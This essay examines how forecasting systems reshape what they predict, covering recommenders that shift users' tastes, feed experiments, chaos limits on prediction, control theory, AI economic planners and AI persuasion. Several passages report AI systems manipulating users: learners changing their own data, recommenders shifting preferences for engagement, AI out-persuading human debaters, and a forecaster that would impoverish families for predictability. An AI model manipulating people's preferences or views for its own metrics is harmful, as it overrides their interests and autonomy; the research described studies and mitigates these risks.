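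Some researchers suggest that engineers first estimate how the data respond to different models and then choose the model with the lowest performative risk, meaning the lowest expected error on the data that result from using it. This should improve accuracy, but it requires the forecaster to study how its predictions influence people, which is also what someone would need to know to manipulate them. Aiming for stability is not a complete safeguard. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, warns that some approaches may favour models that make the data less varied, and describes a method designed to protect underrepresented groups.

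### Learners that change their own data

The music service in the example would not find the extreme forecasts by retraining alone. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied how a learning system might come to change its own data without anyone intending it. They built a simple test in which one choice gives a larger reward now but makes the next round worse. A learner that maximizes only its immediate reward should always make that choice.

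The researchers then added an outer process that repeatedly copied the best-scoring learners in a group. Some learners began giving up immediate reward to improve their later conditions. In a simulated news service, the same kind of process led the recommender to change its audience more. Moving learners between groups of users reduced the problem, because a learner no longer benefited from the changes it had made.

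Companies do something similar when they compare versions of a product on live users. If the music service gave one group of listeners the forecast of 0.5 and another the forecast of 1, then kept the version with the lower error, it would keep the second, even if nobody planned to control the charts.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and colleagues trained recommenders to maximize long-term engagement from simulated users whose tastes changed in response to what they saw. The recommenders shifted users' tastes in ways that raised engagement. The researchers reduced these shifts by estimating how tastes would have developed under a more neutral recommender and penalizing large departures from that estimate.

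Both papers used simulated users whose tastes the researchers had made changeable. The results therefore show that ordinary training methods can produce this behaviour, but not how much real people's tastes will change.

### Experiments with real users

Platforms can easily change what people do on them, if only because nobody can click on a post that the feed doesn't show. Changing people's views seems much harder.

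Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. More than 35,000 people took part, including a comparison group that stayed off for only one week. Staying off the platforms reduced political activity, mainly online. Its effects on polarization, turnout and opinions of the candidates were close to zero, and the study was large enough to estimate them precisely.

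Slanted recommendations also had limited effects on people's policy views in four experiments by Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025). They built a video site that resembled YouTube and altered its recommendations for nearly 9,000 participants. The recommendations influenced which videos people chose. The participants used the site only briefly, so the experiments can't rule out a slow effect on their views over years.

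Other experiments did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of about 1,200 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 US campaign. Volunteers who saw fewer posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms warmed towards that party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more cooled by a similar amount.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithm became more active and moved towards conservative positions on some current issues, but their party loyalty did not shift. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because it had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they continued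 to follow afterwards. Removing a model may therefore not reverse the changes it made in a platform's users.

These experiments suggest that a feed strongly influences clicks and has small effects on political views over weeks or months. Most changed individual users' feeds while their friends and news sources stayed the same, so they could miss effects on a whole society. They also measured changes in users' views but didn't measure whether users became easier to predict, which would matter most here.

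### Scott's argument applied to software

Some writers see these systems as continuing the state projects that Scott described. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade compare machine learning with bureaucracy, since both sort people into categories and treat them accordingly. A government's categories are often crude, but people can usually find out which one they are in and organize with others to change it. An algorithm's categories may be invisible and constantly changing, so someone who keeps losing out under them has no easy way to find other people in the same position.

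*Seeing Like a Data Structure*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, argues that software uses the same simplifications as Scott's officials, but faster and in more places. It adds that people no longer have to make the world legible themselves, or even read the result. One program can find patterns in raw data and another can act on them, so a system may be legible to a machine but not to the person in charge.

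The essay gives several examples of people adapting to these systems, much as French peasants built houses with fewer windows. Amazon drivers hang smartphones in trees to trick the system, songwriters put the chorus near the start because of Spotify's algorithms, and some restaurants call themselves "Thai Food Near Me". But the essay goes too far when it claims that rigid systems were always doomed to fail at the scale of a society, because the shipping container is a rigid system that has lasted for decades.

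The comparison with Scott's states is also weak in places. Soldiers moved Tanzanian farmers by force, whereas a Facebook user can close her account. Leaving is harder for drivers and shops that earn their living through a platform, and for anyone whose friends are all on it. Platforms also don't need their users to be alike. A music service, for example, can respond differently to each listener.

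Platforms can also revise their categories far more often than a state can, since an engineer can retrain a model overnight. Retraining helps when the model has misclassified people, but less when it has changed them, because the new data already include its influence, as they did for the music service that settled at 0.5. To find out what listeners would have chosen without its recommendations, the service would have to turn them off for a random group, and even those listeners would still have the tastes they had picked up before.

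## Whether control removes the limits on forecasting

A music service can make its forecasts come true by promoting the songs it expects to succeed. An AI that could act on much more of the world might be able to make much more of it forecastable in the same way. Some researchers doubt that intelligence helps much, because no amount of it would make a long forecast possible in many physical systems. Others reply that an agent with good control doesn't need a long forecast.

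### Errors that grow fivefold

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson made the sceptical case in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They start from Laplace's claim of 1814 that a vast enough mind could calculate the whole future if it knew every force and the position of every object. But even a mind with unlimited computing power would have to rely on imperfect measurements. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially until they swamp the forecast. Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, a weather simulation does worse than a guess based on the historical climate of the place. That point, beyond which nobody can beat the long-run average, is called the forecast horizon.

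Heninger worked through a simple case on an idealized pinball table, where a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them, *L*, are 5 centimetres. Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. They hit the curved edge at slightly different points, so they leave at slightly different angles. By the time they reach the next disk, the distance between them is at least

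(2*L*/*R*)*d* = 5*d*

Each further bounce multiplies the distance by at least five. If *d* is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the distance after 12 bounces is at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the middle of a disk while the other missed it.

Better measurement helps little. With a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, a forecaster can predict the ball's path for about three bounces. A camera a million times more accurate would add fewer than nine more bounces.

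Heninger seems to be wrong to treat the width of an atom as a limit set by quantum mechanics for something as heavy as a pinball. If the ball weighs 80 grams and moves at a metre per second, the uncertainty principle allows an error roughly ten million times smaller than an atom, and physicists who look for gravitational waves already measure movements that small in 40-kilogram mirrors. But the extra precision would only extend the forecast from 12 bounces to about 22, so his broader point still holds. On a real table, heat, vibration and scratches on the ball would end the forecast much sooner.

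Heninger and Johnson note that people can still forecast averages in simpler chaotic systems, as they do with climate. Even these forecasts fail if the averages themselves drift chaotically, or if the system can settle into quite different patterns depending on how it starts. They conclude that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in a chaotic system, because better plans depend on better predictions.

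### How good players avoid the problem

Skilled pinball players trap the ball on a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them, so they rarely let it bounce around at random. Heninger cites this as evidence that players have to avoid the chaotic parts of the table.

The essayist Gwern Branwen thought the example refuted the argument. He said professionals can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they get tired, so the limit of 12 bounces doesn't usefully limit their scores. He argued that speed, accurate prediction and strong intervention can partly replace one another. In a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, the hot plasma is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds without control. Fairly simple but very fast control systems hold it in place. An upside-down pendulum will even stay upright without any sensor if a motor shakes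 its pivot quickly enough.

A controller can also choose where to intervene. In Gwern's example, someone who wants to reduce hurricane damage could try to break up or steer each storm, or could change tax and insurance rules decades ahead so that fewer people build on the coast. The second plan doesn't need a forecast of any particular storm. The opposite happened behind the Mississippi levees, where protection encouraged people to build.

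The two sides agree more than the tone of their debate suggests. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) accepts that an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic areas. They disagree about how much of the world can be controlled, like a ball at the flippers, and how much is chaotic, like a ball bouncing among the three disks. In favor of Gwern's side, an agent with many possible routes to a goal needs only one that is predictable. But epidemics and wars were not designed with controls like the flippers and ramps that let players direct the ball.

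### Von Neumann and the weather

People who argue that control can replace prediction often cite a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, usually given as "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces it to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who was recalling a talk von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950. The idea is probably von Neumann's, but the words are Dyson's summary and shouldn't be quoted as von Neumann's. Dyson worded it differently when he retold the story years later.

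As Dyson remembered it, von Neumann thought computers would divide the atmosphere into stable and unstable regions. Aeroplanes would then release smoke over the unstable regions to absorb sunlight and change the temperature, which could stop a hurricane before it formed. Von Neumann expected this to be routine in the 1960s. Dyson believed the plan failed because a small push usually moves chaotic air into another motion that is just as unpredictable.

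Dyson's objection works against a single push but is weaker against repeated ones. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that a series of small pushes, each based on a new measurement, can hold some chaotic systems on a regular path. AI Impacts similarly says that anyone controlling the weather would have to adjust their interventions daily.

Control also requires some prediction. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes*, the main difficulty in changing the climate during this period was predicting how the atmosphere would respond to an intervention. A pilot may be able to change a storm with smoke, but can't control it without knowing whether the smoke will weaken it or send it towards a city.

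### Predicting the winner but not the moves

An outsider can sometimes predict what a capable agent will achieve without predicting how. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this with the chess program Stockfish 17 in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. To predict Stockfish's moves, a person would have to play at least as well as it does, but anyone can predict that it will beat an amateur. If the amateur wrote out a game using a best guess for each of Stockfish's moves, Stockfish might well lose that game, but the amateur would still be right to expect to lose the real one.

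Much simpler regulators have the same property. Nobody can predict how far the Corps of Engineers will open the gates at Old River on a given day next spring, because that depends on the rain. But the Atchafalaya will very probably get about 30 percent of the water.

In both cases the observer knows what the agent is trying to do. If people don't know an AI's goal, they can infer from its skill only that it will probably reach some goal. Skill also can't overcome every disadvantage. Even a perfect Go player would lose to an average one who began with enough extra stones. Chess has fixed rules and no measurement errors, so Stockfish's record can't show how reliably an AI would achieve its goals in a chaotic system.

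### When a short forecast is enough

Pinball players can manage with short forecasts because they can correct a mistake with the next flip. In *Prediction* (2021) and an earlier version, *Valuing predictability* (2017), the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen studied when the same is true of planning in general.

Imagine a relief organization that decides each day how many trucks to keep in a coastal town. The best number, θ, changes unpredictably. If the organization chooses *X* trucks today and had *Y* yesterday, its loss for the day is

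½(*X* − θ)² + ½α(*X* − *Y*)²

The first part is the loss from having the wrong number, and the second is the loss from changing it. A higher α increases the loss from changes. Because this loss grows with the square of the change, one large change adds more loss than several small ones that add up to the same total. Each day the organization gets new forecasts for every future day, and it counts a loss tomorrow as β times as bad as the same loss today.

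Millner and Heyen prove that the best choice is a weighted average of yesterday's number and the numbers the organization expects to need on each day from now on. Their formulas give these results when β is 0.95:

| | Cheap to change (α = 0.25) | Expensive to change (α = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on yesterday's number | 17% | 72% |
| Weight on today's expected need | 69% | 9% |
| Weight on tomorrow's | 11% | 6% |
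| Weight on the day after | 2% | 4% |
| Weight on all later days | under 1% | 9% |
| Most valuable forecast | 1 day ahead | 4 days ahead |

The last row assumes that all the forecasts are weak and that, without them, the organization would be equally unsure about every future day. The organization can wait and see if moving trucks is cheap but has to start early if it is expensive, so it gains more from looking further ahead when moving costs are high.

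Longer forecasts become more valuable when changes are expensive or difficult, the planner is patient, and uncertainty grows quickly further into the future. Even then, the most valuable forecast is often for only a few steps ahead. Accurate short forecasts also make long ones less valuable, because the planner can expect better information closer to the time.

Millner and Heyen applied the model to forecasts of hurricane paths. Between 1970 and 2015, errors fell most at the longer ranges, but planners who could adjust fairly cheaply got much of the added value from the smaller improvements at short range. Even when adjusting was very costly, improvements beyond 96 hours accounted for less than 15 percent of the gain.

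People may want long-range forecasts even when the forecasts are inaccurate. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who forecast weather for the US military in the Second World War, recalled that statisticians in his unit found that month-ahead forecasts were no better than chance. The commanding general knew this but asked for them anyway because he needed them for planning.

In an interview with the American Economic Association, Millner advised planners to remember that "you can always adjust". Foresters halfway through an eighty-year spruce rotation could not adjust cheaply. The model includes no irreversible decisions and no disasters that end the planner's chances to correct a mistake. A planner who faces either may badly need a long-range forecast.

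Gwern cited the 2021 paper in support of his view that better control reduces the need for long forecasts. The paper supports a narrower claim, because the planner in its model adapts to changes but can't influence them. Millner and Heyen say their conclusions apply less to large organizations whose actions affect the uncertainties they face. An AI powerful enough to reshape its surroundings would also fall outside the model.

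### The price of control in bits

A controller that keeps correcting a chaotic system needs a steady supply of information, even though it doesn't need long-range forecasts. Suppose errors grow by a factor *a* at each step, and the controller's data only narrow the current error to a range of width *w*. One step later, the width is *aw*. If a sensor sends one of *N* possible messages, the controller can narrow the range to *aw*/*N* at best. The range will keep growing unless *N* is at least *a*. A choice among *N* messages carries log₂*N* bits, so the controller needs at least log₂*a* bits per step.

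If new disturbances arrive at each step, the controller needs strictly more than log₂*a* bits per step. A pinball's error grows fivefold with each bounce, so *a* is 5 and log₂5 is about 2.3. Suppose each bounce also adds a new error of 0.1 millimetres, and the controller receives one message per bounce. If there are five possible messages, the uncertainty left after each message grows by 0.02 millimetres per bounce, without limit. If there are six, which takes about 2.6 bits, the uncertainty settles at 0.1 millimetres.

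Control theorists, including Girish Nair, Robin Evans, Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, proved general versions of this result in the early 2000s. In a linear system, the requirements for all the directions in which errors grow add up:

bits per step > Σ log₂|*a*ᵢ|

Directions in which errors shrink add nothing. The result is closely related to Touchette and Lloyd's bound on what a controller gains from information.

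Over many bounces, forecasting and control need about the same amount of information but at very different times. To forecast the ball's position after 100 bounces, a forecaster would need about 232 extra bits of precision before the first bounce. That means measuring the ball's position to within about 10⁻⁷² metres, which no instrument can do. A controller can collect those bits a few at a time, because each bounce magnifies the remaining error enough for an ordinary camera to detect it before the next correction.

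The controller also has to be strong enough to correct the errors it detects. Suppose its largest push can move the point where the ball next arrives by 1 centimetre. If the ball is already more than a quarter of a centimetre off course, the error would grow to more than 1.25 centimetres by the next disk without a push. Even the largest push would leave the error larger than before, so more information won't help.

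All of this assumes the table stays as it is. If someone cuts a groove between two disks so that errors shrink instead of growing, the ball needs no feedback. The shaken pendulum, paved roads and the corner fittings on shipping containers work in a similar way.

### A million balls

Controlling a million independent pinballs would take about 2.3 bits per ball per bounce. If each ball bounces 20 times a second, that is about 46 million bits a second in total, which a home internet connection can carry. But every ball would also need its own sensor and actuator, because watching one ball closely reveals nothing about the others, and more computation can't make up for a missing actuator.

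Corrections also have to arrive quickly. An error grows 125-fold in three bounces, so a tenth of a millimetre becomes more than a centimetre. Even at the speed of light, a signal takes about 0.13 seconds to reach the other side of the world and return, which is nearly three bounces. Fast processes therefore need nearby controllers, however intelligent the central controller is.

The parts of real systems are rarely independent. If the million balls shared one table, a push that corrected one ball could knock another off course, and about 500 billion pairs of balls could collide. Similarly, an aeroplane that steers a storm away from one coast may send it towards another.

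In problems like these, an AI might be limited by its reach, its speed or the side effects of its actions before it ran out of computing power. But the bit count is only a minimum, because it doesn't include the work of calculating what each push will do, which is easy for a ball but could be enormous for a city.

### What is proved and what is conjecture

The mathematical results in this dispute are more secure than the conclusions people draw from them about AI.

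| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Small errors on the idealized table grow at least fivefold per bounce | Proved |
| Keeping errors bounded takes more than log₂*a* bits per step for each unstable direction | Proved for linear systems with continuing disturbances |
| Short forecasts can be worth more than long ones | Proved in a model where the planner can't influence events |
| A capable agent can usually find a way around chaos | Conjecture, with good examples from games and engineering |
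| Chaos makes important human behaviour unpredictable | Conjecture |
| An AI could control enough of the world to make it forecastable | Conjecture |

The claim about human behaviour probably matters most, because a powerful AI would have to deal with people. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of them can behave either chaotically or quite regularly. Nobody knows whether the whole brain magnifies atomic noise into different decisions, but Heninger and Johnson think this probably makes some important behaviour unpredictable.

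AI Impacts says that chaos in neurons typically magnifies errors in less than a second. Wherever a brain is chaotic, even the best possible copy would soon stop matching the original, so an AI could not plan a long manipulation by simulating every reply its target would make. But a persuader can watch how someone reacts and adjust, and a shop can forecast Saturday's sales without knowing which customers will come. AI Impacts suggests studying how far the most effective brainwashing by humans has gone, which would give more direct evidence than the physics of neurons. It had not done this when it made the suggestion.

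The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, where detailed prediction is impossible and people rely on rules of thumb. As evidence, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. From this they conclude that people using narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligent AI.

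AI Impacts doubts the conclusion because it sees no sign that chaos eliminates the advantage of greater intelligence, though it thinks chaos may reduce it. It also points out that chief executives may owe their jobs partly to charisma. The Swedish data cover only the range of human ability, so they can't show how much a far more capable planner would gain.

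## What an AI controller would change and what it would not

The plans in the earlier cases went wrong for different reasons. Some planners lacked knowledge that local people had, like the Tanzanian officials who put villages on land without water. Others knew a good deal, but they were managing systems whose parts shared a hidden weakness, or that adapted to their control, spread failures quickly or needed more and more upkeep. Still others got what they wanted but harmed other people. A capable AI would probably help most where planners lacked knowledge, and much less where the problem was their aims.

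### Measuring every basket

The French state imposed a standard measure because officials couldn't keep track of all the local ones. An AI might not need the standard. If clerks photographed each basket as a peasant filled it, a program could estimate how much grain the basket held and correct the table for converting local measures every day. The tax office would get a good count while each village kept its own basket. An AI that can use letters, photographs and recorded conversations can take in local detail that a printed form leaves out.

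*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) turns this idea into a theory of why firms might centralize. It starts from Hayek's point that much useful knowledge is local. If only the manager of a café can know her neighbourhood's tastes, she should also own the café, because she will work harder to learn those tastes if she can still profit from what she knows after a quarrel with headquarters. AI weakens this argument by turning her knowledge into data that headquarters can own. It also lets headquarters handle more information at once.

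Let *N* be the number of cafés and *K* the number headquarters can handle. Let α be the share of the value of a manager's extra effort that she could produce without headquarters, and λ the factor by which coordination with the other cafés raises that value. If the cafés are alike, central ownership is better whenever

λ > (*N*/*K*)[1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)]

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.5, coordination must multiply the value of effort by more than 15 if headquarters can handle only ten cafés. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, a factor of just over 1.5 is enough.

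Their evidence comes mostly from before modern AI. In the 1980s a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies forecast customer traffic and produced instructions for each shop on when to mix dough, bake and give away samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and managers at headquarters decided what each store would stock. These systems responded to local differences, but they used simple figures, such as sales and customer traffic, and the products were standard. Both companies added computing to a business that was already simplified, so neither shows that a central office can manage without the simplification.

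The economist Avi Goldfarb thinks AI could just as well decentralize control. He points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that in a franchise, the knowledge hardest to write down, such as marketing skill, is often at headquarters, while the local manager follows a manual. A manager with an AI that had those skills might leave the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen but expect centralization wherever coordination matters a great deal. The outcome depends heavily on how many people get access to powerful AI, which their model doesn't address.

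### Knowledge that nobody recorded

AI can acquire some of what Scott called mētis. Older software needed explicit rules, but *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) notes that AI learns from examples, so it can pick up skills nobody can state as rules, and a firm can then use those skills on a large scale. A harbour pilot couldn't write down his feel for the currents, but a model might learn much of it from records of thousands of dockings.

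Someone has to make those records first. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that much of what organizations know is not written down, and that AI may have to learn it separately in each organization. Learning about economic policy or new drugs also requires experiments on people, which societies limit for good reason.

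The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of its apparent accuracy came from the doctors' own judgement, much as the factories Scott described depended on workers who improvised.

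People may also stop producing the knowledge that an AI learns from. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* models a community in which people who work out their own problems also add a little to what everyone knows, and AI advice replaces some of that effort. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café manager likewise has less reason to study her customers once she can't profit independently from what she learns. An AI might therefore learn everything today's pilots know about a harbour but have nobody to learn from when the sandbars move.

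False reports are a separate problem. A lord who profits from a large basket has a reason to fool the clerk's camera. An AI could make crude lies harder by checking reports against other evidence. For example, a satellite image would quickly have exposed a Tanzanian "village" that consisted of surveyors' stakes. But people learn what the AI checks, and Goodhart's law applies to any measure it uses to reward or punish them.

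Some uncertainty would remain even if everyone told the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of events such as elections have a high "irreducible error" due to chance, and that skilled people are already almost as accurate as possible. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained human forecasters at such questions, though better models could prove them wrong. If they are right, even a ruler with an excellent AI would have to rig an election to be sure of the result.

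### Simulated taxpayers

A planner with enough computing power could try to get around the Lucas critique by testing each policy on simulated people who adapt to it.

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) built such a test for income tax in *The AI Economist*. Their simulated workers gathered materials, traded them and built houses, and learned by trial and error to get the most income for the least work. A planner, also a neural network, set the tax rates at the start of each simulated year and shared the revenue equally. Because the workers and the planner disrupted each other's learning, the team first trained the workers under random taxes, then let the planner start to learn.

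In a very simple economy where a standard tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez is optimal, the planner's taxes matched the formula's. In a richer economy with four people, the planner beat the formula by 8 percent on a measure of average welfare and by 12 percent on one that combined equality with productivity. It did so even though the workers learned tricks to lower their tax bills.

A later project, *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), used language models to simulate 100 workers with skills and life stories based on US census data. Each worker chose how many hours to work. Another language model proposed changes to the tax brackets and observed the effect on welfare.

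| | AI Economist | LLM Economist |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 4 or 10 | Up to 100 |
| How they decide | Neural networks trained to maximize their own utility | One small language model playing different characters |
| What they can do | Move, gather, trade, build | Choose working hours, and vote in some runs |
| Result against the Saez schedule | 8% higher welfare in one four-person economy | Lower welfare in both main tests |

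The AI planner in *LLM Economist* did worse than the Saez schedule, although the paper's abstract claims an improvement on it. With seven tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare 93 percent above its level under current US rates, while the Saez schedule raised it 114 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI, since the team found the Saez schedule by searching for improvements on the AI's own.

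The planner also had to wait for the workers. When it changed taxes every 8 steps, it reached 62 percent of the best possible welfare, because the workers hadn't finished adjusting to one schedule before the next arrived. With 128 steps between changes, it reached 90 percent. A faster computer can shorten the wait in a simulation, but real people may take years to change jobs or move house.

Zheng and colleagues write that their method does not suffer from the Lucas critique because the workers adapt to each policy, but this is true only for the kinds of adaptation the programmers allowed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the planner's advantage depends on the chosen definition of welfare and on there being no responses outside the modelled actions. A simulation of France in the 1790s that let peasants choose only how much to farm would have missed the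 bricked-up windows. In *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the project, the planner could see everyone's position, income and resources, so nobody could hide earnings from it. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) says that the team does not endorse using the simulated policies in real policymaking.

Language models are a doubtful substitute for people in other ways. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) notes that developers generally don't optimize them to reproduce human behaviour accurately. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared real consumers with "digital twins", language models set up to answer as those consumers would. The twins matched the consumers' average judgement of which fees were fair, but their answers varied less. They also knew the definitions of fees far better than real consumers, and their political views predicted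 their opinions on regulation too well.

A planner can get the average right and still do harm if it underestimates how much people's needs vary. Suppose families need 100 kilograms of grain on average, with a standard deviation of 20, but the planner's simulated families have the same average and a standard deviation of only 10. If needs follow a bell curve, a ration of 120 kilograms leaves about 2 percent of the simulated families short and about 16 percent of the real ones.

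### Persuading people

A controller could also try to change what people want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had weeks of notice and could win £1,000.

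The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

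The AI seems to have won by supplying more information faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

This is strong evidence that AI can influence people in a text conversation, but that kind of influence is far from control of a population. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, the participants had agreed to take part, and nobody argued the other side. Afterwards, just over half of the proposal's opponents still did not support it. Even so, a shift of a few points could decide a close vote if the effect lasted and the other side had no AI of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation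 experiment doesn't settle whether they are right, since people often give to charity willingly.

### Different models with the same mistakes

An AI controller would probably use many models, or many copies of one, and might have some check the others. Checking works only if the models fail on different questions. Different models could still share a weakness, as nearly all the maize hybrids of 1970 did, even though they came from different companies and had different pedigrees.

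*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same answer. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so a buyer who picks the best model from each of several companies may find that their errors are less independent than expected.

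The effect on voting can be large. If fifteen independent judges are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority is right more than 99 percent of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had fifteen models vote on multiple-choice questions. The majority was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, though some of those answers were presumably lucky guesses. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

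Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since people and models can both fall for a tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to account for this. For each pair of models, it takes the cases where at least one is wrong and counts how often both give the same wrong answer. It then compares the result with a baseline that reflects how often other models agree on wrong answers to the same questions. If a pair exceeds the baseline, the two models probably have something in common besides the questions they were given.

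The evidence from forecasting that AI models make similar errors is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models from different companies on 568 events. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All three models' errors therefore include the same outcome, which alone pushes the correlation up. If half of all events happen, two forecasters who each pick a probability between 0 and 1 completely at random will have errors with a correlation of 0.75.

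Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' biases after ChatGPT appeared. He found none, but his sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

### Speed and upkeep

An AI at Three Mile Island could have compared all the alarms and readings at once and would probably have suspected a leak long before the operators did. It would still have needed to doubt a light that showed only the command sent to the valve. Fast automation also leaves people less time to step in when it is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in US share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading after sharp price moves, which loosened the coupling by slowing the market.

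AI could make upkeep cheaper by planning inspections and repairs better. On the lower Mississippi, it might produce the forecasts that a flexible split at Old River would require. But sediment would keep arriving, and someone would still have to dredge it, because control requires equipment in the right place as well as information. Cheaper planning could also make further layers of control worth adding, as cheap energy does in Tainter's theory, so the total cost of upkeep could rise.

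### Predictable for whom

Suppose a planner can hold every family to 50 sacks of grain a year, or leave them alone to harvest between 70 and 110. Holding them to 50 makes the harvest perfectly predictable but leaves every family worse off every year. An AI rewarded for accurate forecasts would choose it.

Giving the AI a better goal means deciding whose welfare counts and how much. In one run of the *LLM Economist*, three workers elected one of themselves to set taxes each year. Two of them kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up about 25 percent worse off. That society was stable and easy to forecast, but Karten and colleagues compare it to the tyranny of the majority.

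In several of the historical cases, people limited such harm by refusing to cooperate. Tanzanian farmers smuggled their maize, and factory workers could cut output by following the rules. They could do this because the planner needed them. *The Turing Trap* (2022) likewise argues that employers have to pay people and listen to them as long as useful knowledge is only in people's heads, and that power can become more concentrated once machines have that knowledge. In slides for a talk on their chapter, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) list weaker unions and less reason to educate people among the possible results.

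Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that states and economies have served people partly because they depended on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills those roles instead, people could gradually lose influence, even if no AI tries to seize power.

One reply is that needing people's cooperation was never a very strong check on rulers, since it did not stop Stalin from starving the peasants who grew his grain. Another is that this check has also worked against elected governments, as when truck owners tried to shut down Chile's economy. A third is that people would still have votes, courts and property, and Goldfarb expects that if AI spreads as widely as personal computers did, individuals will become more capable too. But courts and elections also depend on officials to carry out their decisions,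 and a person with a capable AI can still lose her bargaining power if her employer has one that does her job.

Oil states offer a rough comparison, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing most people. Many are autocracies, but Norway is a democracy, perhaps because it was already one when it found oil. A government that doesn't need its citizens' money may therefore still answer to them if they secured that right beforehand. The comparison understates the possible change, because even an oil state needs soldiers and police who will follow its orders, and a government with sufficiently capable AI might not need them.
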